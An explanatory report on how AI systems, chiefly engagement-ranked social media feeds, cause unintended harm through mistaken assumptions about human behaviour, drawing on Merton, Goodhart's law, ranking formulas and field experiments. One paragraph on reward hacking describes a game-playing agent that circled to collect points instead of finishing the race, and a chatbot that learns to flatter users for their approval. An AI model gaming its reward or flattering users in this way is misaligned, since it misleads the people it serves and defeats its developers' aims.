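# Unintended Consequences of AI Systems Built on Mistaken Assumptions about People and Society

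## What counts as an unintended consequence

An unintended consequence is an effect that an action was not meant to have, whether or not anyone foresaw it. Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems have such effects because they break. Others run exactly as their designers planned but still do harm, because the plan relied on a mistaken belief about how people choose, how groups adapt or how institutions function. For example, the designers of a video site may assume that people like every video they click on, or a hospital may assume that its doctors will check a program's advice. More careful engineering of the same plan will not prevent this kind of harm.

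Much of the evidence concerns recommender systems, software that selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting their reactions. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviews 144 articles on such systems in social media, online retail, city navigation and generative AI. It describes the effects on users as potentially long-lasting and often unintended, and the research as fragmented, with different fields giving the same outcome different names. The basic terms for classifying unintended consequences were in use before computers existed.

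### Merton's analysis

Most of the definition of an unintended consequence comes from a short 1936 article by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. The article is about deliberate action in general, by individuals and organisations.

Merton began by separating unforeseen effects from undesirable ones. An effect that nobody foresaw may be welcome, and one that somebody planned may look harmful to everybody else. Time spent on social media illustrates the difference. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram replaced the usual ranked feed with a roughly chronological one for some users. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months. A person who regrets the extra time that ranking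 brings has some claim to have been harmed. But if a company ranks posts to increase time spent, the extra time is an intended consequence.

Merton also gave two warnings about method. First, an effect that follows an action may have another cause. His example was economic recovery, which may or may not result from the government measures that preceded it. Similarly, if a country grows more divided in the years when its citizens take up social media, social media may not be the cause. Second, people restate their aims after the event, like the rider in Merton's article who is thrown from his horse and claims he was simply dismounting. An analyst therefore has to establish the aim from evidence other than the actor's later account.

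Merton then asked why people fail to foresee what their actions bring about, and gave five reasons.

Ignorance is the most obvious source. Merton's point was partly that finding out the facts takes time and effort, and people often have to act first. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, a 2026 report of a large field experiment, offers an AI example. It tracked outcomes on a platform for two months after a change to its recommendations, and found that the algorithm's own learning could outweigh and even reverse the intended effect. A standard short test, which measures users' direct responses, would not have revealed this. *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) lists complexity separately from ignorance, and that label suits this case because designers can know every part of a system without knowing how the parts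 will interact.

People can make mistakes in reading the present situation, predicting the future from it, choosing what to do, or carrying it out. Merton thought the most common mistake was to assume, out of habit, that what worked before will work again. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos to maximise clicks. Cunningham and colleagues report that when it switched to a mixture of clicks and watch time, clicks fell in the short term and retention (how much people keep coming back) rose in the long term. The old design was based on the assumption that clicks were a better guide to what kept viewers than they turned out to be.

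Merton's next factor is the "imperious immediacy of interest," in which someone wants the immediate result of an action so badly that they don't consider its further consequences. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later established that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

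Basic values work in a similar way to interests. A person does what a principle requires without weighing the consequences. Merton had in mind Max Weber's Protestants, whose hard work and thrift produced the wealth that eroded their austerity. In a computing example, *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) cites interviews with open-source developers of deepfake software, which makes realistic fake images and video. The developers felt unable to control what others did with their code because of the core principle of open source.

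The last kind of unintended consequence comes from predictions that change what they predict. A public forecast becomes a new fact in the situation, and people respond to it. Machine learning researchers call the general phenomenon performative prediction. Merton suggested that Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers partly defeated itself by helping to spur the labour organising that slowed the trend. A recommender system's predictions can fulfil themselves, because they determine what people see and nobody can click on a post they were never shown. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) formally describes how recommendation policies shape the data on which platforms train and evaluate them.

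### Unintended and unanticipated

Uber's engineers did not intend the death, but they knew that emergency brakes are there to prevent crashes, so it is hard to call the risk unanticipated.

Merton's title uses the word "unanticipated", but later writers mostly preferred "unintended" and treated the two words as synonyms. In a 2015 article, *Unintended but Not Unanticipated Consequences*, the social scientist Frank de Zwart objected that this habit obscures effects that decision makers foresaw and did not want, but accepted for the sake of something else.

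Every unanticipated consequence is also unintended, because nobody can aim at an effect they do not foresee. But an unintended consequence can be anticipated. Suppose a company expects a new ranking formula to spread more false stories and dislikes the prospect, but launches the formula anyway because it also expects more visits. The company anticipated the spread of false stories without intending it. Do and colleagues deliberately use "unintended" broadly to include effects that innovators could have foreseen and did not address, though they acknowledge the complaint that the word can serve as an excuse.

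In practice, anticipation varies in degree and, in a large company, from person to person. An analyst may have written a memo about a harm that the executive who approved the launch never considered. In that case, saying "the company knew" is accurate about the analyst but not the executive.

### First-order and second-order effects

A first-order effect is what a system does directly to people or things, such as moving a post higher on the screen or returning worse search results. A second-order effect arises from how people, institutions or the system itself respond to the first-order effect.

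*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on Microsoft's search engine Bing in which researchers deliberately made search results less relevant for some users. At first, those users put more effort into rewording their queries to finish the same task. Then they gradually lost confidence in the engine and came back less often. The worse results were the first-order effect, and the rewording and loss of confidence were responses to it. Those two responses could have given opposite impressions to anyone watching the figures, because a rise in queries can look like a rise in use.

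Second-order effects often show up only in the aggregate. Pappalardo and colleagues separate effects on individual users from systemic ones. For example, a navigation app can give each driver a sensible route but jam a side street by sending too many drivers down it. An investigator couldn't identify the cause from any single driver's record.

A second-order effect can also be intended. Meta says that one of the predictions used in Facebook's ranking is how likely a user's interaction with a Page's post is to encourage the Page's administrator to share more content that the user would value. This is a deliberate attempt to change what publishers do through what readers do. An effect is therefore second-order because of how it comes about, whether or not anyone intended it. Problems tend to start with second-order effects that are unintended, because a designer who thinks only about the direct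 effect has no reason to look for the effects that follow from it.

### Misuse, malfunction and reward hacking

Accounts of AI risk usually begin with two other kinds of harm, malicious use and malfunctions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for instance, has chapters on both before its chapter on systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market and human autonomy.

Misuse means that someone deliberately uses the system to do harm, such as cloning a voice to rob a pensioner, even if the developer never wanted that harm. A malfunction means that the system fails to do what its designers built it to do, as when a self-driving car mistakes a lorry for open sky. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in both cases people focus on the last step in the causal chain, the bad user or the faulty machine. They propose a third, structural perspective, based on how a technology changes the situation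 in which people act. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. The trains ran as intended, but some historians think the interlocking timetables helped to cause and widen the war by forcing governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all.

Most harm from mistaken assumptions about people is structural in this sense, but structural harm can also occur without any mistake. In an arms race, for example, each side may understand where the race leads.

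A system built on a false belief can also be said to contain a fault, so unintended consequences need to be distinguished from malfunctions. *The Role of Normware in Trustworthy and Explainable AI* (2018) separates implementation faults from design faults. An implementation fault is an error in building the system, such as a bug. A design fault comes from a limited conception of the setting, when a situation arises that the designers did not consider. The paper adds that designers can seldom consider every situation when the setting is human society, because people behave in too many different ways. Mistaken assumptions about people are design faults, and debugging will not find them because the code matches the specification.

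Reward hacking looks similar but is a separate problem. Developers train many AI systems by giving them a numerical reward for good performance, and a system may find a way to collect the reward without doing the task. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. The unintended consequences covered in this report occur when a system does its task but people or institutions respond in ways its designers did not expect. The two problems overlap when the reward consists of people's reactions, as it does for a chatbot trained on its users' approval. If the chatbot learns to flatter users, it has exploited its reward, and its developers have also misjudged what approval means.

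### How a ranked feed works

The engagement-ranked feed is the most studied system of this kind. Engagement means recorded user activity such as clicks, watch time, comments, shares and return visits. X (2026), formerly Twitter, has published the code for its "For You" feed with a description of each stage. The feed has four stages, not counting supporting infrastructure.

1. The system collects candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. A separate model finds others across the whole platform by their similarity to what the user has engaged with before. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, blocked authors and the like.
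2. A model predicts, for each candidate, the probability of each possible reaction. X's list has fifteen, among them liking, replying, reposting, watching a video, lingering on the post, muting the author and reporting the post.
3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. The weights for muting, blocking and reporting are negative.
4. It sorts the posts by their totals and shows the top of the list.

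The third stage fits on one line:

score = (weight₁ × probability of reaction₁) + (weight₂ × probability of reaction₂) + …

Facebook's version is broadly similar. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a lightweight model first cuts the available posts to about 500, and the system then scores each for relevance and ranks them. Real formulas are also more complicated than the line above. Cunningham and colleagues say the core is typically a weighted sum of predicted reactions, with hundreds of further terms and adjustments.

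A post's score depends heavily on the weights. X's 2026 description gives the formula without them, but Twitter released a set in 2023. Taken at face value, as in CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, they made a like worth half a retweet, a reply worth 27 retweets, and a reply that drew a response from the original author worth 75. Platforms often adjust such numbers, and Twitter had already changed the file once by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* discussed it. The example below applies those ratios to two imaginary posts, with made-up probabilities and a retweet counted as 1.

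| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a retweet | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photograph | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.39 |
| A stranger's angry accusation | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.025 + 0.02 + 1.35 = 1.395 |

The user is four times as likely to like the photograph as the accusation, yet the accusation scores more than three times as high. Had the three reactions counted equally, the photograph would have ranked first, by 0.23 to 0.12. The model's predictions are the same in both calculations, so the order depends on how much a reply counts. Whoever sets that number assumes something, knowingly or not, about what people mean when they reply.

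A reply in this formula is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing that matters. Software can't directly measure whether a post was worth someone's time, so designers use what it can count. Meta acknowledges that "no one prediction is a perfect gauge" of a post's value to the user, and gives this as its reason for combining models. Its Feed has more than 100, some of which predict how users would answer a survey question about whether a post was worth their time. Combining proxies helps if their errors differ, but much less if they all err in the same direction, for instance if anger raises comments, shares and viewing time together.

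### How an A/B test decides which version stays

Suppose an engineer at such a company thinks that replies should count for more, as Facebook's managers decided about comments in 2018. The company would usually run an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions of a product. It assigns some users at random to the new formula and leaves others on the old one. After a set period, it compares the groups on chosen measures, such as clicks, posts viewed or days active. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce is good evidence that the new formula caused it. If the measures improve, the company will probably launch the change for everyone, though Sigerson and colleagues note that managers also weigh other benefits and drawbacks.

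Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 of these tests a year, according to the same paper, and a typical test lasts from three days to three months. The outcomes companies care about usually take longer to appear. The paper's standard problem is to use seven days of engagement data to predict how a ranking change will affect daily active users after six months.

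A ranked feed relies on two proxies. Its formula uses predicted reactions to estimate value to the reader, and tests of changes to the feed use a week or two of engagement to estimate long-term results. A change that looks good after a month can look bad after two years. Over thousands of tests, the choice of measure shapes the product in a way that perhaps no single person chose.

Merton's warning about purpose is hard to apply to a platform because "the platform maximises X" can mean four things, which Cunningham and colleagues distinguish. X could be a goal for the whole company, such as revenue or daily active users. It could be a team's target over six to twelve months, checked against a group of users who did not receive the team's new features. It could also be the measure used to decide on a launch after a week or two, or a term in the ranking formula. A company's leaders can sincerely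 pursue long-term value while its ranking formula favours quarrels. Beliefs about people connect each level to the next, and any of these beliefs can be false.

### Three questions to ask of any case

A harm counts as an unintended consequence of a system only if the system caused it, which Merton warned can be hard to establish. Random assignment gives the strongest evidence, although the behavior of people exposed to the system may still affect those in the comparison group. Without an experiment, the minimum check is whether the harm began before the system was introduced and whether it also grew in places where the system wasn't used.

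The best evidence of whether designers held a false belief about people or institutions dates from before the harm: design documents, the measures a team chose, and what its members told each other at the time. In the Uber case, the engineers do not appear to have held such a belief. They had switched off the brake and knew why it was there, so the failure was not chiefly a misunderstanding of how people behave.

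One question is whether better knowledge was available at the time, from published research, warnings from staff or outsiders, or tests that the company could have run at a reasonable price. Merton remarked that knowledge takes effort to acquire, and almost any harm looks foreseeable to someone with unlimited time and hindsight. A fair standard is therefore what a competent team would have found out before launching to that many people.

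How we judge a harm depends on whether the system caused it, whether its designers held a false belief, and whether anyone could have corrected that belief. If the system did not cause the harm, the designers' beliefs hardly matter. If it did and they had the facts right, either they knew the risk and went ahead, or something broke. If the harm came from a false belief that nobody could have corrected at the time, it was bad luck. If someone could have corrected the belief, the harm was an avoidable mistake, and it is worth asking why nobody prevented it.

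## Taking what people do for what they want

Engagement-ranked feeds are built on the assumption that what people choose shows what they want, which economists call revealed preference. Stated preferences are what people say they want when asked.

It is practical for platforms to rely on behaviour because users leave a record of it with every swipe, whereas few answer surveys. But that record may be a skewed sample of what people care about. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and vary less from person to person. A system that learns to predict behaviour would therefore learn mostly about these reactions. The argument is conceptual, and Lerman does not estimate how large the effect is.

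*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that even a platform run only for its users' good can harm them if it takes their behaviour for their preferences. The argument sets aside a common explanation for unsatisfying feeds, which is that platforms make money from attention whether or not users benefit.

### A well-meaning platform

Kleinberg and colleagues introduce their model with the example of a party host who notices that a guest has finished the potato chips. Refilling the bowl might be kind, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. The model splits a user into two decision-makers. The impulsive "System 1" reacts only to the item on the screen. The reflective "System 2" weighs the whole visit, decides whether to open the app, and can end a session whenever System 1 isn't in control.

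The outcome depends on four quantities:

- p is the chance that an item makes the user go on to the next one on impulse. The paper calls this "moreishness".
- q is the chance, after each item, that the user still has something to gain from the next.
- v is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 is gaining anything.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time that one item takes.

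A session then has two parts. The useful part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item leaves the user better off by v − W. After that the user would like to stop, but impulse may carry them on for another p/(1 − p) items on average. Those items bring nothing and still cost W each. Adding up the two parts gives:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

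If the net value would be negative, system 2 doesn't open the app.

Suppose q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1. The user gets 10 useful items, each worth 0.5 more than the alternative, for a total gain of 5. The table shows what happens as the platform selects more moreish content and nothing else changes.

| p | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
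| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | none, as the user stays away | 0 | 0 |

The platform can measure how long sessions last but not what they are worth to the user. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, sessions get 27% longer and the user loses three quarters of the benefit, yet an A/B test of the change would look like a success.

Session length peaks at p = 5/6, the point at which the visit becomes worthless to the user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net value of zero. Measured engagement would climb steadily until a heavy user suddenly quit.

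These problems can arise without greed, since a browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed purely for the user's benefit would go wrong in the same way if it could learn only from clicks and viewing time.

### When engagement and welfare rise together

Revealed preference is sometimes a good guide to what people want. If impulse plays no part (p = 0) and the platform finds better content, so both q and v go up, sessions get longer and users gain more from them. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove, more generally, that maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep serving.

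Mixed cases are harder to judge, because a post that is difficult to stop reading may also be a better post. Suppose that v in the example rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. Net value then rises from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5, but falls to 4.2 at p = 0.8. Sessions lengthen from 10 items to 11 to 14. A team that took longer sessions as a sign of higher net value would be right about the first change and wrong about the second, and it could not discover the mistake from the session data alone.

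Engagement can be misleading even when people don't act on impulse. A long series of instructional videos may hold people for longer than one short video because it takes longer to teach them what they came to learn. With p = 0, raising q from 0.9 to 0.95 and lowering v from 1.5 to 1.2 doubles the session to 20 items but cuts its net value from 5 to 4. According to the paper's main theorem, engagement can point to the wrong content only if that content is more moreish than the best alternative, or if it holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per item.

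A platform could check for this problem by surveying users after their sessions, but it would need to survey users of the feed both before and after the change. Comparing long and short sessions on the same feed would be falsely reassuring. In the original example, raising p to 0.8 made users worse off. Yet with p at 0.8, the paper's formulas imply that beyond about nine items, longer sessions are on average more satisfying than shorter ones, because a very long session usually means that the user found a lot to enjoy.

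The model assumes that items are independent of each other and that people can judge what a visit is worth on average. It ignores habit, although using an app today makes people want it more tomorrow. It also doesn't estimate how often real users act on impulse against their own wishes.

### How much of their use people would rather avoid

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to measure this in a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults recruited through ads on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The economists then randomly assigned two treatments, independently of each other.

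One treatment was a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. The limits took effect the next day, and in most cases users couldn't immediately override them. Nobody paid participants to use the tool, yet 78% of those who had it set limits that constrained them and kept using them into the final weeks. App use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks. If people's moment-to-moment choices fully reflected what they wanted, they wouldn't value a tool that blocks those choices.

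The other treatment paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, which is evidence of habit. Participants predicted this persistence accurately. They also knew that the payments were coming, which gave them a reason to start breaking the habit early, but they hardly did.

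Allcott and colleagues put these results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total. For comparison, unwanted items make up 29% of a session in the worked example when p is 0.8, although the two models define excess use differently.

The 31% is less certain than the 16% the experiment measured directly, because it depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how demand responds to price. The experiment also used volunteers during the first months of the pandemic, and its surveys guided them through choosing their limits, which probably made the tool more effective than it would be on its own. But the estimate went up when the economists reweighted the sample to resemble the American population more closely.

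People differed widely around that average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief based on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones.

The experiment shows that time spent is an unreliable measure of what people want. It doesn't show how much of the unwanted time engagement ranking causes, because it didn't change how the apps chose content.

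### What ranking added on Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied ranking itself in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about both sets of tweets, mixed together in random order. Because the chronological set reflects people's deliberate choice of whom to follow, comparing the two sets shows what the algorithm added to that choice.

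One question was whether participants wanted to see on Twitter tweets like the one they were rating. On average, they rated the algorithm's selection 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological one. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and by a common rule of thumb 0.2 is a small effect.) They rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

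The tweets the algorithm selected were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets, and more hostile toward the other party, by 0.24. Participants felt somewhat worse about their political opponents after reading them, though this does not establish whether such feelings last.

Milli and colleagues predicted that people would feel happier and less angry reading the ranked feed, because platforms use A/B tests to find the ranking that brings users back. This prediction also relied on revealed preference, and it was the only one of their five main hypotheses that failed. Readers felt slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

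The audit has limits. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The algorithm may also have influenced whom they followed, and therefore what appeared in their chronological feeds. X has since changed the algorithm, which predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023 and now predicts more.

Still, people in the industry had noticed the same gap. Cunningham and colleagues quote a 2018 post in which Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that people engage more with content that comes close to breaking the platform's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

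### The defence of revealed preference

Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's "actual" ones, but this is a choice of perspective, and nothing in the model proves it right. Someone may say they want more foreign news because it sounds respectable, but sincerely enjoy the comedy clips they watch instead. A platform that replaced the clips with foreign news would be overriding that person's choices for their own good, and such paternalism is worrying from a company with a billion users.

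The time-limit experiment partly answers this objection because it relies on choices as well as opinions. Participants chose to restrict themselves and gave up money for the chance. Anyone who thinks that choices reveal preferences has to explain why the same person sets a limit in the morning and scrolls until it interrupts them at night. The objection does count against a uniform cap on use, which would also restrict the 42% who were content as they were. Allcott and colleagues therefore favour tools that people can adjust or turn off. They suggest asking whether users would choose any given design feature in advance, and acknowledge that research has not yet separated addictive features from merely entertaining ones.

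A product that people overuse can still do more good than harm. Allcott and colleagues put the total loss from self-control problems among American social media users at about $20 billion a year. They cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users from $50 billion to more than $300 billion of value a year.

A defender can also point out that people keep coming back to ranked feeds, which is evidence that they value the feeds but weak evidence of how much. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms have kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and that those users spend less time on the platform and return less often. People in one such group, which Twitter began in 2016, saw about 38% fewer posts a day. In the two-system model, opening the app is a reflective decision, so return visits are better evidence of value than long sessions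 are. But the user in the worked example keeps returning while net value falls from 4 to 1. Real people may also return out of habit, or because their friends are there, even if they wish the platform did not exist.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the two-system model to study whether users can correct a feed themselves by ignoring what they don't want. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. To get better recommendations later, the listener has to skip songs they would enjoy now. In the model, this works only for users who look far enough ahead, which can mean very far. Everyone else ends up serving the algorithm's goal. Adding a small, deliberately inconvenient signal, such as an extra click to show disapproval, makes it much easier for users to teach the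 algorithm what they want.

Surveys have problems too. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already asking users about individual posts and training models to predict how everyone else would answer. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained only about 4% of the variation in answers. Several found that a model's accuracy varied by subject or user.

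A more troubling objection is that people's considered wishes may be bad for public debate. Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty tweets that each participant had rated and built a new feed from the ten that the participant most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked one. But almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. Ranking by stated preference might therefore give people a calmer feed with fewer tweets from the other side.

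This result comes from a very small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. Readers might have welcomed civil posts from opponents if there had been more of them. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, the new feed had far less hostility and no longer tilted towards the reader's own side.

The answer may also depend on how people are asked. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 to put together an ideal news feed for an invented person, partly to discourage them from giving answers just to look good. The participants prioritised accuracy and diversity, and rated the results as more satisfying than a feed that maximised engagement. The study excluded people whose behaviour already matched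 their stated preferences, so it can't show how common the gap is. Still, someone might plausibly reject an opponent's tweets one at a time and also ask for a varied feed.

### Ranking by what people say they want

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 6,488 people. Some received recommendations based on their actual preferences, and others on what they ideally wanted to prefer. The second kind attracted somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off and were more likely to say their time had been well spent. A company that judged the two systems by clicks would have chosen the one that served its users less well.

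*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes software that generated a feed from an interview with each user. Participants preferred this feed to a baseline 48% of the time, preferred the baseline 29% of the time, and otherwise had no preference. A more structured, manual way of specifying a feed did no better than chance, with participants preferring the resulting feed 33% of the time and the baseline 28%. Interviews seem to draw out wishes that people find hard to express through settings.

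Large companies report that they can improve satisfaction and engagement together. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Meta began asking a random sample of viewers how well a video matched their interests. According to the answers, when Meta's earlier rules of thumb identified a video as a match, they were right only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey was right 63.2% of the time. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, adding the model's score to the ranking formula increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%, and reduced low ratings by 6.84%.

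This is progress, and it suggests that some of the conflict between engagement and satisfaction came from crude measurement. But the survey question is narrow, since a football video may match a fan's interests perfectly even when the fan has already watched more than they wanted to. In the two-system model, the survey could raise the average value of an item without measuring how many unwanted items follow. Meta also feeds its existing engagement predictions into the new model, and the resulting score gives a video only a modest boost or a demotion.

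Other short-video systems show a similar pattern. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that training on questionnaires improved both stated satisfaction and watch time in a seven-day test. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) describes a method for correcting bias in satisfaction data, which produced further gains when engineers added it to that system. But the second paper's measures of "user satisfaction" are return visits, time in the app, watch time, number of videos viewed, likes, follows, shares and comments. These measures assume that people who use the app more are more satisfied, which is the assumption that the questionnaires were supposed to replace.

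A company can even choose its survey questions by how well the answers predict retention. *Retentive Relevance*, a study by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compared three questions that asked users whether a recommended video was worth their time, whether it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return for more like it. Each question drew about 59,000 to 76,000 responses across 18 countries. Without any survey data, a model could predict with 78% accuracy whether someone would come back the next day. Adding answers about returning raised its accuracy to 83%, while answers about worth or interests made no significant difference.

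The researchers then used predicted answers to the question about returning in the ranking formula. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%, so users probably benefited a little. Bakhshi and colleagues caution that such short periods cannot establish long-term value. Their comparison of questions has two possible explanations. One answer about one video may be too noisy to predict anything, or people may come back whether or not their time was well spent. If the second explanation is right, a company that chooses survey questions by how well they predict retention will discard the question closest to what its users value.

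## When people change their behaviour to suit the measure

Publishers, video makers and political parties depend on ranked feeds for an audience, so they study what ranks highly and produce more of it. A measure that was once a fair guide to quality may then stop being one.

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments rely on them to control the economy. The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a related point about public programmes in the same decade. According to Campbell's law, the more officials use a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. If a school teaches only what is on the test, its scores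 stop showing how much the pupils know, as Goodhart's law would predict. The teaching also gets worse, which is the kind of distortion Campbell described.

### Extreme scores and deliberate ones

A measure can fail even if nobody reacts to it, because a ranking picks out the highest scores. Suppose a post's score depends partly on how much readers value it and partly on how controversial it is, and that the two are unrelated and follow bell curves of the same width. If a post scores 10 points above average, then on average 5 of those points come from value and 5 from controversy. The posts at the top of the feed are therefore more valuable than average, but only by half as much as their scores suggest. If controversy varies three times as widely as value, only 1 of the 10 points comes from value on average.

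A measure can also fail because people change their behaviour to score well on it. A publisher who notices that controversial posts score better will write more of them, and may drop the useful articles that used to score fairly well. The original link between score and value held among posts whose authors weren't trying to raise their scores, so it may not hold once authors start trying.

One way to separate the two failures is to re-rank an archive of old posts with the new formula. People wrote those posts before the formula existed, so if worse ones rise to the top, the cause is how the formula selects posts. If new posts get worse over the following months, people may be adapting to the formula.

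### YouTube's move to watch time

When YouTube ranked videos by clicks, some uploaders adapted to the measure. Viewers decide whether to click based on a video's title and thumbnail (the small still picture that advertises it), so uploaders could win clicks with a picture of something that wasn't in the video. YouTube switched to a mixture of clicks and watch time in 2012 largely to stop this.

Suppose 100 people see each of two video thumbnails. Ten click on the honest one and watch for six minutes each, or 60 minutes in total. Thirty click on the misleading one and leave after half a minute, or 15 minutes in total. The misleading video gets three times as many clicks but only a quarter of the watch time.

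The new measure, watch time, was harder to game because a viewer who feels cheated can leave. But it gave uploaders a reason to stretch a six-minute explanation to twelve minutes. If the same people watched all of the longer version, the video's watch time would double, but they would have learned nothing more.

### Why Facebook wanted more comments

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's product teams would change their goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively consuming media on Facebook, especially video, was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result.

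Internal documents, many later disclosed by the former employee Frances Haugen, show that the company also had a commercial motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), published in the Wall Street Journal, reported that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017. People had been writing fewer original posts for years, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that Facebook's teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they had concluded that professionally made content was probably one reason.

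The two motives were compatible. In an internal training video, an employee said that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them. The plan depended on comments being a sign of meaningful contact, in which case a feed that produced more of them would be good for both users and Facebook.

### How Facebook set the points

The team had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. According to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz, 2021), a CNN report on the internal notes, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also used experiments that added likes or comments to some posts to predict how many more original posts people would write in response. The weights therefore reflected what kept people posting as well as what they valued.

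A like was worth 1 point, and an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth 5. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Significant meant roughly five or more words or, for messages and reshares, a photo or video. (The two reports differ on replies to event invitations.) Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

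The table applies these points to two invented posts, assuming that all interactions are between friends and that friends have a multiplier of 1. The actual feed used predicted interactions, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Interaction | Points each | Photograph of a new puppy | Complaint about cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 100 likes = 100 | 10 likes = 10 |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 20 "love" = 100 | 30 "angry" = 150 |
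| Significant comments | 30 | 5 comments = 150 | 25 comments = 750 |
| Reshares with added text | 30 | none = 0 | 3 reshares = 90 |
| Total | | 350 | 1,000 |

The puppy gets nearly twice as many interactions as the complaint about cyclists, 125 to 68, but the complaint scores almost three times as many points. People usually admire a puppy in fewer than five words, while an argument about cyclists can continue for hours.

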